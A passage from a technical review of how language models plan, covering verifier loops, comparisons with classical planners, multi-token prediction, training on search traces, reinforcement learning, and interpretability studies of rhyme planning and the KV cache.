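| Long Blocksworld problems | 23.6% | 98.2% | 52 | 139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.7% | 43.6% | 43 | 203 |
| Hard graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 27 | 56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 68 | 432 |

The most striking result was on long Blocksworld problems. The model usually failed these on its first attempt, but within seven rounds it had proposed a valid plan for almost all of them, a gain that far outweighed the cost of the verifier and the extra attempts. In calendar scheduling, a small ordinary model in the loop outperformed the reasoning model o1-mini working alone, at a slightly lower price.

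### Frontier models against competition planners

Language models can produce valid plans by themselves, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if the validator VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners in the comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

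| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a common baseline planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's performance fell only slightly when the names were disguised, which retrieval by familiar names can't easily explain. In four of the domains, its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure, for example identifying Sokoban from a grid with things to push. In the other four it never identified the domain, yet it solved 134 tasks, down from 141 with ordinary names.

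The gains were uneven. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, and 44 of 45 in a domain about making sandwiches. Repeating a pattern of actions works well in both. It solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Sokoban (15 against 22) and in Rovers, which is about coordinating vehicles on another planet (16 against 31). In Blocksworld, it often used the known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works, so even very long plans need little search. The scores therefore show that a model can produce long, valid plans from formal rules, but they are weaker evidence that it can search through many alternatives.

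The tasks also accepted any valid plan, however inefficient. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

### What is left of the original argument

The constant-time premise still holds for a single token, but a model can do more computation for an answer by writing more steps, and reasoning models do this on harder problems. When the names in the problems were disguised, o1-preview wrote more reasoning tokens for problems with longer solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more reasoning tokens with disguised names than with ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

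Kambhampati and colleagues replied in a footnote to the 2024 paper that chain of thought changes the original prompt. That is true of each forward pass, but their conclusion still doesn't follow, because an ordinary processor also does a fixed amount of work per cycle and can run a search for as long as it stays on.

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch and ran them in a loop with an external memory. At each step, the model reads one short instruction and writes new instructions, any actions to take, and a pointer to the instruction it should read next. The input stays about the same size, so each step takes about the same time. The system solved over 99% of new Blocksworld problems without a planner or an outside world model. But its training examples all unstacked everything first, so the network had learned to execute a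 planning procedure that people had chosen.

Written steps may also look like a search without being one. Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers on a formal solver's intermediate steps and solutions. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well, and did better on problems unlike those in training. The constant-time premise still fails as long as the extra tokens add useful computation.

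The objection that language models can't guarantee a correct plan has held up best. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a separate program, VAL, was needed to establish which plans were valid. A user who needs a correct plan still needs such a check, however high the model's average success rate. For problems already written in PDDL, a classical planner usually takes less compute as well. Most errands, trips and software projects have no PDDL file, though, so a person or a model has to write a description for the checker, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that description.

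*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) explains the success of reasoning models in terms of the same loop. During training, a model such as DeepSeek-R1 proposes many solutions, outside programs check the final answers, and the weights are adjusted to make correct answers more likely. The paper describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. On this account, the outside check happens during training instead of during planning, so the finished model's plans are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

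## The view that planning should be trained into the weights

If training can build an outside check into a model, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, a well-trained model might not need an outside planner. On this view, better plans come from changing the weights, by training the model to imitate good examples or by reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning ends before the user's task arrives, so it can store planning habits and lasting facts in the weights, but not the route for this afternoon's errands. The claim is therefore that a well-trained model should have the skill to plan a good route for any set of errands, wherever it then stores that route.

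### A shortcut at a five-way junction

In ordinary training, the network predicts each token of a correct answer with the earlier tokens of that answer already in its input, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that on tasks that need look-ahead, those earlier tokens can give away the later ones and stop the network from learning to plan.

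Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that training may never produce a good predictor. The more familiar complaint is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error more than 86% of the time. But a program could catch such errors and go back, as long as the network usually predicts well.

They test this with a star graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node and only one arm ends at the goal. Here is a small one with five arms:

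```
10 → 31 → 5  → 88
10 → 62 → 17 → 40
10 → 9  → 73 → 26
10 → 54 → 3  → 91
10 → 20 → 66 → 12
```

The prompt lists the 15 links in random order, then the start (10) and the goal (26). The answer is 10, 9, 73, 26. Every graph has different numbers, so memorising answers doesn't help. The problem is easy to solve backwards. The only link that ends at 26 comes from 73, and the only link that ends at 73 comes from 9, which is next to the start.

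Teacher forcing offers an easier way to predict most of the answer:

| Token to predict | Part of the answer already visible | Links that lead on from there |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | Five |
| 73 | 10, 9 | One |
| 26 | 10, 9, 73 | One |

A network can predict 73 and 26 correctly by finding the link that starts at the last visible node and copying its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network learns this shortcut, its error on 73 and 26 is close to zero, so training on those tokens no longer moves the weights towards the backward method.

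The network can then learn only from the 9, which provides little training signal. It predicts the 9 correctly only if every backward look-up is right, so a partly correct method does no better than one that is entirely wrong. With ten candidate operations for each of three look-ups, there are 1,000 combinations to try, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

The network does learn that the first step must go to one of the five neighbours of node 10. It picks one, with a one-in-five chance of being right, and then follows that arm to its end without a mistake. In the experiments, accuracy on new graphs of the same shape stayed at about 1/*d* for *d* arms, even after training on 200,000 graphs. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a different kind of network. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the networks almost always followed its arm,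 except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

Even small networks learned the task when the training answers ran from the goal back to the start, so the failure came from the order and form of the training target, not from the architecture. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan offer the star graph as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction can teach any task. They also conjecture that harder tasks have the same problem, though they concede that this is hard to test. A novelist, for example, may need to settle a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page.

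### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is to make the network predict later tokens before seeing the earlier ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer tokens in the network's input with dummy tokens, so that it had to find the whole path from the graph. On most graphs, the networks couldn't fit even the training data, but on some easier ones they learned to solve new examples.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, use a gentler method. The network keeps one shared stack of layers but has *k* output heads, each of which predicts a different future token. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

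$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ell_1(t) + \cdots + \ell_k(t)\right], \qquad \ell_m(t) = -\log p_m(x_{t+m})$$

Here $p_m(x_{t+m})$ is the probability that head *m* assigns to the correct token *m* places ahead, given only the first *t* tokens. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. With *k* = 2, the network in the example has to predict both 9 and 73 given only 10, so it can't look up 73 from 9. This directly rewards pre-caching, since the activations at one position have to help predict later tokens too. After training, the model can write one token at a time with the first head alone. Gloeckle and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model.

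*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% however much data they had, while models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. On 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one token to 28.2% with two and 87.5% with seven. The gain was much smaller on Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 but with varying targets, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

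To see how the method works, Huang, Zhou and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network on the smallest star graph. They proved that the first layer learns to attend to the goal and the second to the node just before the goal. The extra head reads the first layer directly, which gives that layer its own training signal. Under next-token training, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and the network doesn't learn to work backward from the goal.

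On trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work, next-token training improved with more data, though multi-token training was still better in most settings. Next-token training can therefore teach some look-ahead when the task has no easy shortcut.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that two-token training modestly raised accuracy in Blocksworld, from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set and from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest. The map of possible states was fixed, so the weights could store both the map and a method for using it. In star graphs the node numbers change each time, so a model can carry over only a method from one graph to the next.

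Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model forms a longer plan before it starts writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure this in networks the size of the smallest GPT-3. They compressed all the activations computed from the prompt into a single code *A*, and the top-layer activation behind each later token into another code *B*. They then calculated how much one code reveals about the other, a quantity called mutual information:

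$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if the codes are independent. If it stays high for tokens far ahead, the model's computation on the prompt is related to choices it makes much later.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token after the first. On path-finding problems it stayed high, and for short paths the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. This pattern appeared under both kinds of training and is consistent with a model that works backwards from the goal.

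Each path-finding graph had two correct paths and a decoy. This let the researchers compare how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct path the model didn't take with how much it revealed about the decoy:

| | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, paths of 4 nodes | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy, paths of 6 nodes | 60% | 85% |
| Unused correct path vs decoy, 4 nodes | 7.6 times | 6.3 times |
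| Unused correct path vs decoy, 6 nodes | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

Multi-token training helped on the longer paths and spread the information slightly more evenly across the steps. It didn't help on the shorter paths, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two types of training across their tests. How far ahead the activations held information depended more on the task than on the type of training. The measurements are correlations between compressed codes, which the researchers use only for comparisons, not to measure planning directly.

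### Learning from the record of a search

A model can also learn from the search that produced a plan, including its dead ends. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm, in *Beyond A\**. A\* keeps a list, called the frontier, of places it has found but not yet explored. It always explores the place with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

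Suppose that a maze has three cells in its bottom row and one more cell, the goal, above the right-hand end. The start is in the middle of the row. Written in the format that Lehnert and colleagues use, with the column and row of each cell followed by its two costs, the trace would be:

| Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 1 0 c0 c2 | Put the start on the frontier: cost 0, estimate 2 |
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | Explore the start |
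| create 0 0 c1 c3 | Add the cell on the left, with a total of 4 |
| create 2 0 c1 c1 | Add the cell on the right, with a total of 2 |
| close 2 0 c1 c1 | Explore the right-hand cell, because its total is lower |
| create 2 1 c2 c0 | Add the goal |
| close 2 1 c2 c0 | Reach the goal |
| plan 1 0, plan 2 0, plan 2 1 | Write out the shortest path |

The trained networks reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without an error for more than 90% of new mazes. They also needed far fewer training examples than networks that learned only from finished plans, and this advantage grew on larger mazes. The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where a network with 45 million parameters found the shortest solution to 86.8% of new puzzles after training on plans alone and to 90.8% after training on traces.

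The researchers then shortened the search. For each training puzzle, the network wrote 32 traces, and a program kept the shortest that still ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the original. After three rounds of training on these, the network, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the puzzles optimally with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A\*, so it had learned more than how to copy the algorithm. It didn't necessarily use less computation, since every token of the trace needs a forward pass and a step of A\* needs only a little arithmetic. Lehnert and colleagues also warn that traces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so training on hard problems takes a great deal of computation.

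Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a language model on much messier records, which included wrong turns that a clean solution would leave out. In their version of Countdown, the task might be to make 32 from 2, 5, 8 and 10. A record could multiply 5 by 8 to get 40, then add 10 to get 50, which can't be combined with 2 to make 32. It would then go back to 2, 10 and 40, subtract 10 from 40 to get 30, and add 2.

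The researchers used 12 simple search strategies to produce 500,000 traces, of which only about 57% reached the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on these traces solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for a model of the same size trained on 500,000 clean solutions. Unlike the clean solutions, the traces included examples of what to do after a wrong step.

The model's searches were mostly sound, with errors in only 0.8% of the states it explored, and didn't closely match any one of the 12 strategies. Its accuracy was still slightly below the strategies' average. Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that networks can do about as well after training on traces unrelated to the problem, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that a model's written search produces its answers.

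*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) adds help from known solutions. A program replaces one step of the model's trace with a step from the solution and deletes everything after it. The model continues the search from there. The resulting traces keep the model's own style of search but reach the target more reliably.

### Rewarding plans that pass a check

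A trace has to come from somewhere, and for most real tasks no algorithm can supply one. Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes needs only a way to score the result. In a common version, the model makes *n* attempts at the same problem, and attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, gets an advantage of

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose a model proposes eight plans for the three blocks and a validator accepts two. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25, so each valid plan gets an advantage of +0.75 and each invalid one −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore strengthen a skill that a model shows occasionally, but it has trouble teaching one that the model never shows.

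Gandhi and colleagues then applied outcome-based training to their Countdown model, rewarding correct and short searches. They also tried a simpler method that samples many traces and trains only on the correct ones. The improved models solved 36% of the problems left unsolved by the search strategies that generated their training traces, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Those problems came from the training set, but the models couldn't have learned the solutions from the traces, because the strategies had never found them.

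DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with this kind of reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. R1 solved nearly eight times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' competition tasks as GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same year. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of the gap is due to reinforcement learning. R1 also lost about two-fifths of its score when the names were disguised, so some of its skill depended on familiar words.

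### Tasks that outlast the context window

Rewards are harder to use when each attempt takes many hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model mainly to reproduce machine-learning research, which involves reading a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take about 12 hours and fill the context window several times.

The researchers first collected thousands of long transcripts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into pieces that fit the context window. Each piece began with the task and the reading of the paper, and overlapped with the previous one, so the model learned to continue working when most of the middle of the transcript was missing. They then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six. Another language model scored each attempt against a detailed list of requirements,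 which is less exact than checking with a validator.

On PaperBench, a test of this kind of work, the average score went as follows:

| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Plus split transcripts | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the source of the transcripts, scored 69.8. The largest gain came from imitating those transcripts, and the average attempt also grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. So the model may have learned to keep working as much as to plan better, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores alone. The harness also contributes to this persistence by making the model read the paper first and initially blocking the command that ends the task.

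The gains from reinforcement learning carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. After training on split transcripts, the model fixed 304 of 500 software bugs, completed 7 of 48 hard command-line tasks and solved 15 of 300 security problems. After reinforcement learning, it fixed 314 bugs, completed 8 tasks and solved 23 problems. It also reached at least the median human result in six of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from five, but fell below the median in two where it had previously reached it. Liu, Ma and colleagues describe this as generalisation, and all four scores did rise, but the gains outside PaperBench are small enough that another run could erase several of them.

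### A skill in the weights and a plan on the stack

Training can also teach a model to rely on external state. Futuhi and Sturtevant, whose looped transformers solved Blocksworld, call their design Chain of Computation. How it divides the work is clearest in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a tower of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

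One version of the system keeps its instructions on a stack, a list that a program reads and changes only at the top. For two disks on peg A that have to reach peg C, with B as the spare, it works like this:

| Instruction at the top | What the network writes | Left on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Move a tower of 2 from A to C | Three new instructions | Tower of 1, A to B; disk 2, A to C; tower of 1, B to C |
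| Tower of 1, A to B | Action: disk 1 to B | Disk 2, A to C; tower of 1, B to C |
| Disk 2, A to C | Action: disk 2 to C | Tower of 1, B to C |
| Tower of 1, B to C | Action: disk 1 to C | Nothing |

The weights contain the rule for breaking up a tower, and the stack contains the steps left for the current one. The network receives only one instruction at a time. After training with 15% of the distinct instructions held back, it solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks, the longest of which takes 1,048,575 moves. An earlier version, which had to calculate the position of the next instruction, solved 92% of puzzles of up to 15 disks with 5% of the instructions held back, and 41% with half held back. Most of its failures were errors in that calculation.

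The networks applied the procedures they had learned even when no steps were needed. When a small network was given a stack of pancakes that was already sorted, it flipped the smallest one twice before stopping, because it had never seen a sorted stack in training. With 100 Blocksworld training examples per size, the network solved every test problem at the sizes reported, but with five per size it solved 94% of problems with 6 blocks and none with 40. All the test problems were within the range of sizes used in training, and Futuhi and Sturtevant leave longer problems and unfamiliar kinds of problems for future work.

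They also taught a network to carry out depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. The network failed in 1 of 450 maze searches. When they put Qwen3.5-9B, a general model 778 times larger, in the same loop, it completed none of them, with or without a worked example in the prompt. It usually went wrong at the first step.

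## Is a plan stored once or worked out again at each token?

The Tower of Hanoi system stores its remaining moves in a stack that anyone can inspect. An ordinary language model has no such list unless it writes one. When a later token fits an earlier goal, the model may be using a plan it formed earlier or may have worked out the goal again from the text. "Again" can mean three things here, and arguments about the question often confuse them.

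### Three meanings of "again"

Suppose a program deletes the KV cache halfway through the second line of the carrot couplet and reruns the model on the text so far. The model recomputes the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and can use them at later positions as before. The plan is still the same, just as Anna's plan is the same if her card gets wet and she copies it out.

Alternatively, the model could look back at "grab it" at every word of the second line and infer again how the line must end. The contents of the activations at the line break would then not matter. Ben likewise works out his answer again at each door, and he normally reaches the same one because the facts that determine it haven't changed.

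Sometimes, though, the facts allow more than one answer. After the bank, Ben can go to the cleaner or the library. If he chose the cleaner at breakfast but has since forgotten, he may now choose the library. Likewise, "grab it" sets the rhyme for the next line, but both "rabbit" and "habit" fit.

| Meaning | What a later token draws on | Can the result change? | Is there a stored plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
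| Recomputing | The old activations, which the program has rebuilt | No, apart from small numerical differences | There can be |
| Inferring afresh | The original cue in the text | Only if an inference goes wrong | No |
| Deciding again | Whichever options the text leaves open | Yes | No |

### Is the KV cache a memory?

People discussing transformers online have long disagreed about whether the KV cache counts as memory. Some call it an optimisation. They argue that because a program can delete and rebuild the cache, the model mathematically reads its whole context as if for the first time whenever it produces a token. Others reply that nothing is wiped between tokens, since each new position reads detailed vectors from all the earlier positions, not just the words.

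The first side is right that the cache normally adds no information to the text, but a later token can still use a value computed earlier without working it out again, as the second side argues. For example, later positions can read "rabbit" from the line break in one attention step, whether the cache is old or newly rebuilt. So the fact that the cache can be rebuilt from the text doesn't settle whether the model has a stored plan. That depends on which earlier positions the later tokens use and what information those positions hold.

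The second side can also exaggerate how much later tokens can read. Information never moves down to a lower layer, so, as *information flow in transformers* points out, only some later operations can use a value the model has computed. Later positions also can't read the many intermediate numbers that each layer's small network computes but doesn't output. Even a model that stores a lot may therefore have to repeat some of its work.

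The cache usually adds no information beyond what is in the text, but there are exceptions. For example, when a context window is full, a program may drop the oldest tokens but keep the keys and values of the rest. The model computed those keys and values while the old tokens were still visible, so they can carry information that the remaining text doesn't contain.

Experimenters can also deliberately put information in the cache, as *Latent Introspection* did to test whether a model could detect an added concept. With the most helpful prompt, accuracy reached 84.0%. The researchers could recover up to 1.36 bits of information about the concept, slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. In some conditions the effect was too weak to appear in the model's sampled answers but still visible in its middle layers. The post *latent introspection and other open source introspection*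 describes 16 prompting conditions for such a test, some of which explained how information flows through the cache.

When processing later tokens, a model can thus use information that exists only in the cache. But the experimenters put that information there, so the result doesn't show that models store plans in the cache on their own.

### A rhyme at the line break

A successful probe doesn't show whether a plan is stored or worked out again at each token. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons a probe might find possible futures in a hidden state. The state may encode facts about the environment from which those futures follow, the model may have computed them at that moment, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct them itself. More than one can be true at once.

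In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui combined probes with activation patching to test 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets whose opening lines came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at a single position.

The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes predicted words at that distance far better in the couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break outperformed probes at words in the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's lead over the probe at the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter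 model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

The line break could have picked up the rhyme just by attending to the word before it, and later tokens may never use that information, so what looks like a plan stored there may not be one.

To find out, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They took activations from the "fear" run and put them in the same position in the "fright" run. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the model must have used what they had inserted. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations at all layers at once:

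| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break. When the researchers patched it one layer at a time, patches at the rhyme word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break became effective at about the same layer and peaked at 63% at layer 33 (95% interval: 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B kept using the rhyme word while they wrote the second line, although a probe could also read the rhyme from their line breaks. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

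The transfer of rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break depends on a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30. To isolate these heads, the researchers changed only the rhyme word's activation and recorded what the heads passed to the line break. They then ran the original prompt and inserted only those recorded outputs. Inserting the outputs of five heads together produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% peak. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

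These rates are rough because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A larger test with steering vectors gave the same overall result. Steering layers 30 to 40 at the line break changed Gemma's rhyme 85–95% of the time, but steering there had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models.

### Looking back late, and looking one word ahead

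Hanna and Ameisen traced what the Qwen models do instead. After a first line ending in "stayed", Qwen3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, and attention carried features for the "-ayed" sound from there into the second line. Those features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

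Qwen can therefore look up the rhyme late in the line and use it for the few remaining words, instead of working it out at every token. This would explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little backward planning in couplets, since a model that looks up the rhyme halfway through has already written half the line without it.

Their tests with "a" and "an" give stronger evidence of looking ahead, but over a much shorter distance. One objection was that the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, simply because it resembles the output vector for that word. To test this, the researchers amplified the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The benefit of amplifying them mostly disappeared, so the planning features work largely through other features that promote the right article.

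Another objection was that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of planning in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation seems less likely. Smaller models could work out that the answer was 1 and still write "there are 1 dog".

However, choosing "an" doesn't require a stored plan, because the model infers "accountant" and selects the article in the same forward pass. In the next pass, it could either read the "accountant" features from the earlier position or infer the word again from "handles financial records", and the sentence would be the same either way.

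### Planning or improvising

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish planning from improvisation one token at a time. They count a feature as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. If suppression removes the later token only when applied just before it, they call it improvisation. They exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where suppression produces nonsense.

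Gemma 2 2B, given the same carrot line that Anthropic had given Claude, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria for planning. Features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", and produced "habit" only at the last word. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude but didn't.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python problems that it could solve, and their method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1. When it wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature already promoted the "1" that would come eight tokens later in the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket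 instead and the program failed its test.

The model therefore seems to have written the comma because a sorting rule was coming. But the experiment doesn't show that it kept a plan for the "1". Once the bracket is closed, there is no place for a sorting rule, so the "1" would disappear even if the computation at later tokens never used the feature. Any test that changes the next token has this problem, because the new text can itself change everything after it.

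A second example is weaker still. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which have the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. That word comes before the name of the problem, and no position can use later text, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula in particular. They acknowledge that some features that meet their criteria also promote many unrelated tokens.

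The researchers also tested the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and it gave the right formula when the researchers suppressed those for the minus sign. They infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans more than it creates the ability to plan. With only 13 planned problems, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

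### How planning can be "universal" and rare

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upward. Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal, and Ma and Rui found an active planning site at the line break in only one of the 14 models they studied. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

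Successful steering at the rhyme word is not evidence of a stored plan. Steering makes the word's activation resemble that of, say, an "-ight" word. A model that stores a plan would then store one for "-ight" and end the next line with a matching rhyme. But a model that stores no plan and attends back to the rhyme word at every token would end the line the same way, because the "-ight" cue would be there each time.

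Maar and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish a stored plan from one worked out again at each token either. It requires an earlier representation that encodes some property of the goal word, and a representation of the sound of "fright" meets that requirement for any word that rhymes with it. Their test of backward planning, in which models completed a second line without seeing the first, has the same limitation, because a model that rereads the cue as it writes can also choose words that lead up to the rhyme.

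| Study | Evidence it counts | Could a model pass by rereading the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the ending and the words before it | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A feature causes the later word and a context that suits it | Yes, if the model rereads early enough |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature changes the next token and removes a later one | Yes |
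| Ma and Rui | A change at the line break redirects the rhyme | No |

Maar and colleagues found some evidence of rereading. In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads that carry the rhyme attend to the rhyme word and the line break from every token in the second line, but they affect the output only at some of those tokens, usually near the end. The researchers suspect that part of the rhyme information comes directly from the rhyme word rather than through the line break, which would explain why steering at the line break works slightly less well. Gemma 2 9B seems to both store the rhyme and reread it.

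In all 23 models, the coming rhyme influences the words before it. This is a real form of looking ahead, and it is fair to call it "universal" within those model families. But there is evidence that later tokens use something stored at the line break in only three models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Separating a stored rhyme from a reread one

Even for Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui note that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when an experimenter has inserted it. They suggest further experiments on the heads that carry out the handoff. A direct test would leave the activations alone and block attention instead, so that words in the second line can't read one of the two positions:

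| Change while the model writes the second line | If later words use a rhyme stored at the line break | If later words reread the rhyme word |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to "fright" | Still rhymes with "fright" | Loses the rhyme |
| Block attention to the line break | Loses the rhyme | Still rhymes with "fright" |
| Replace the line break's state with one from "fear" | Rhymes with "fear" | Rhymes with "fright" |

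Ma and Rui ran the experiment in the last row. The experiments in the first two rows would show what the model uses in a normal run, provided the line break has received the rhyme before the block begins. The experimenter would also have to check that no other position, such as the comma, had a copy of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues did cut attention in Gemma 3 27B, to check whether the second line depends on the model attending to these two positions.

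The rhyme word's own position needs a different test, because its activation might contain either the sound of "fear" or an instruction to rhyme with it. An experimenter could take the replacement activation from ordinary prose ending in "fear", which doesn't need a rhyme. If this redirected the couplet as well as an activation taken from verse, the position would hold only the sound as a cue, without an instruction to rhyme.

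Even a clear answer for rhymes might not apply to longer plans. A rhyme depends on one word a few tokens back, which a model can look up in a single attention step. Storing that word elsewhere saves almost no computation, which may be why most of these models don't. A plan with many dependent steps takes much more computation to work out again at each token, and may need more layers than the model has, so storing it or writing it down would help more. Ma and Rui want to extend their method to prose, code and multi-step reasoning to find out whether models use the handoff for planning in general or only for rhyming.

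Only part of the plan for the errands can be worked out again from the prompt. With the cleaner's cash-only rule in the prompt, a model can work out at every step that the bank must come before the cleaner, without storing anything. But the prompt doesn't determine whether the cleaner or the library should follow the bank, so if the model has already chosen one, it can't recover that choice by inferring the goal from the prompt again.

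## Can a model keep a choice it has not written down?

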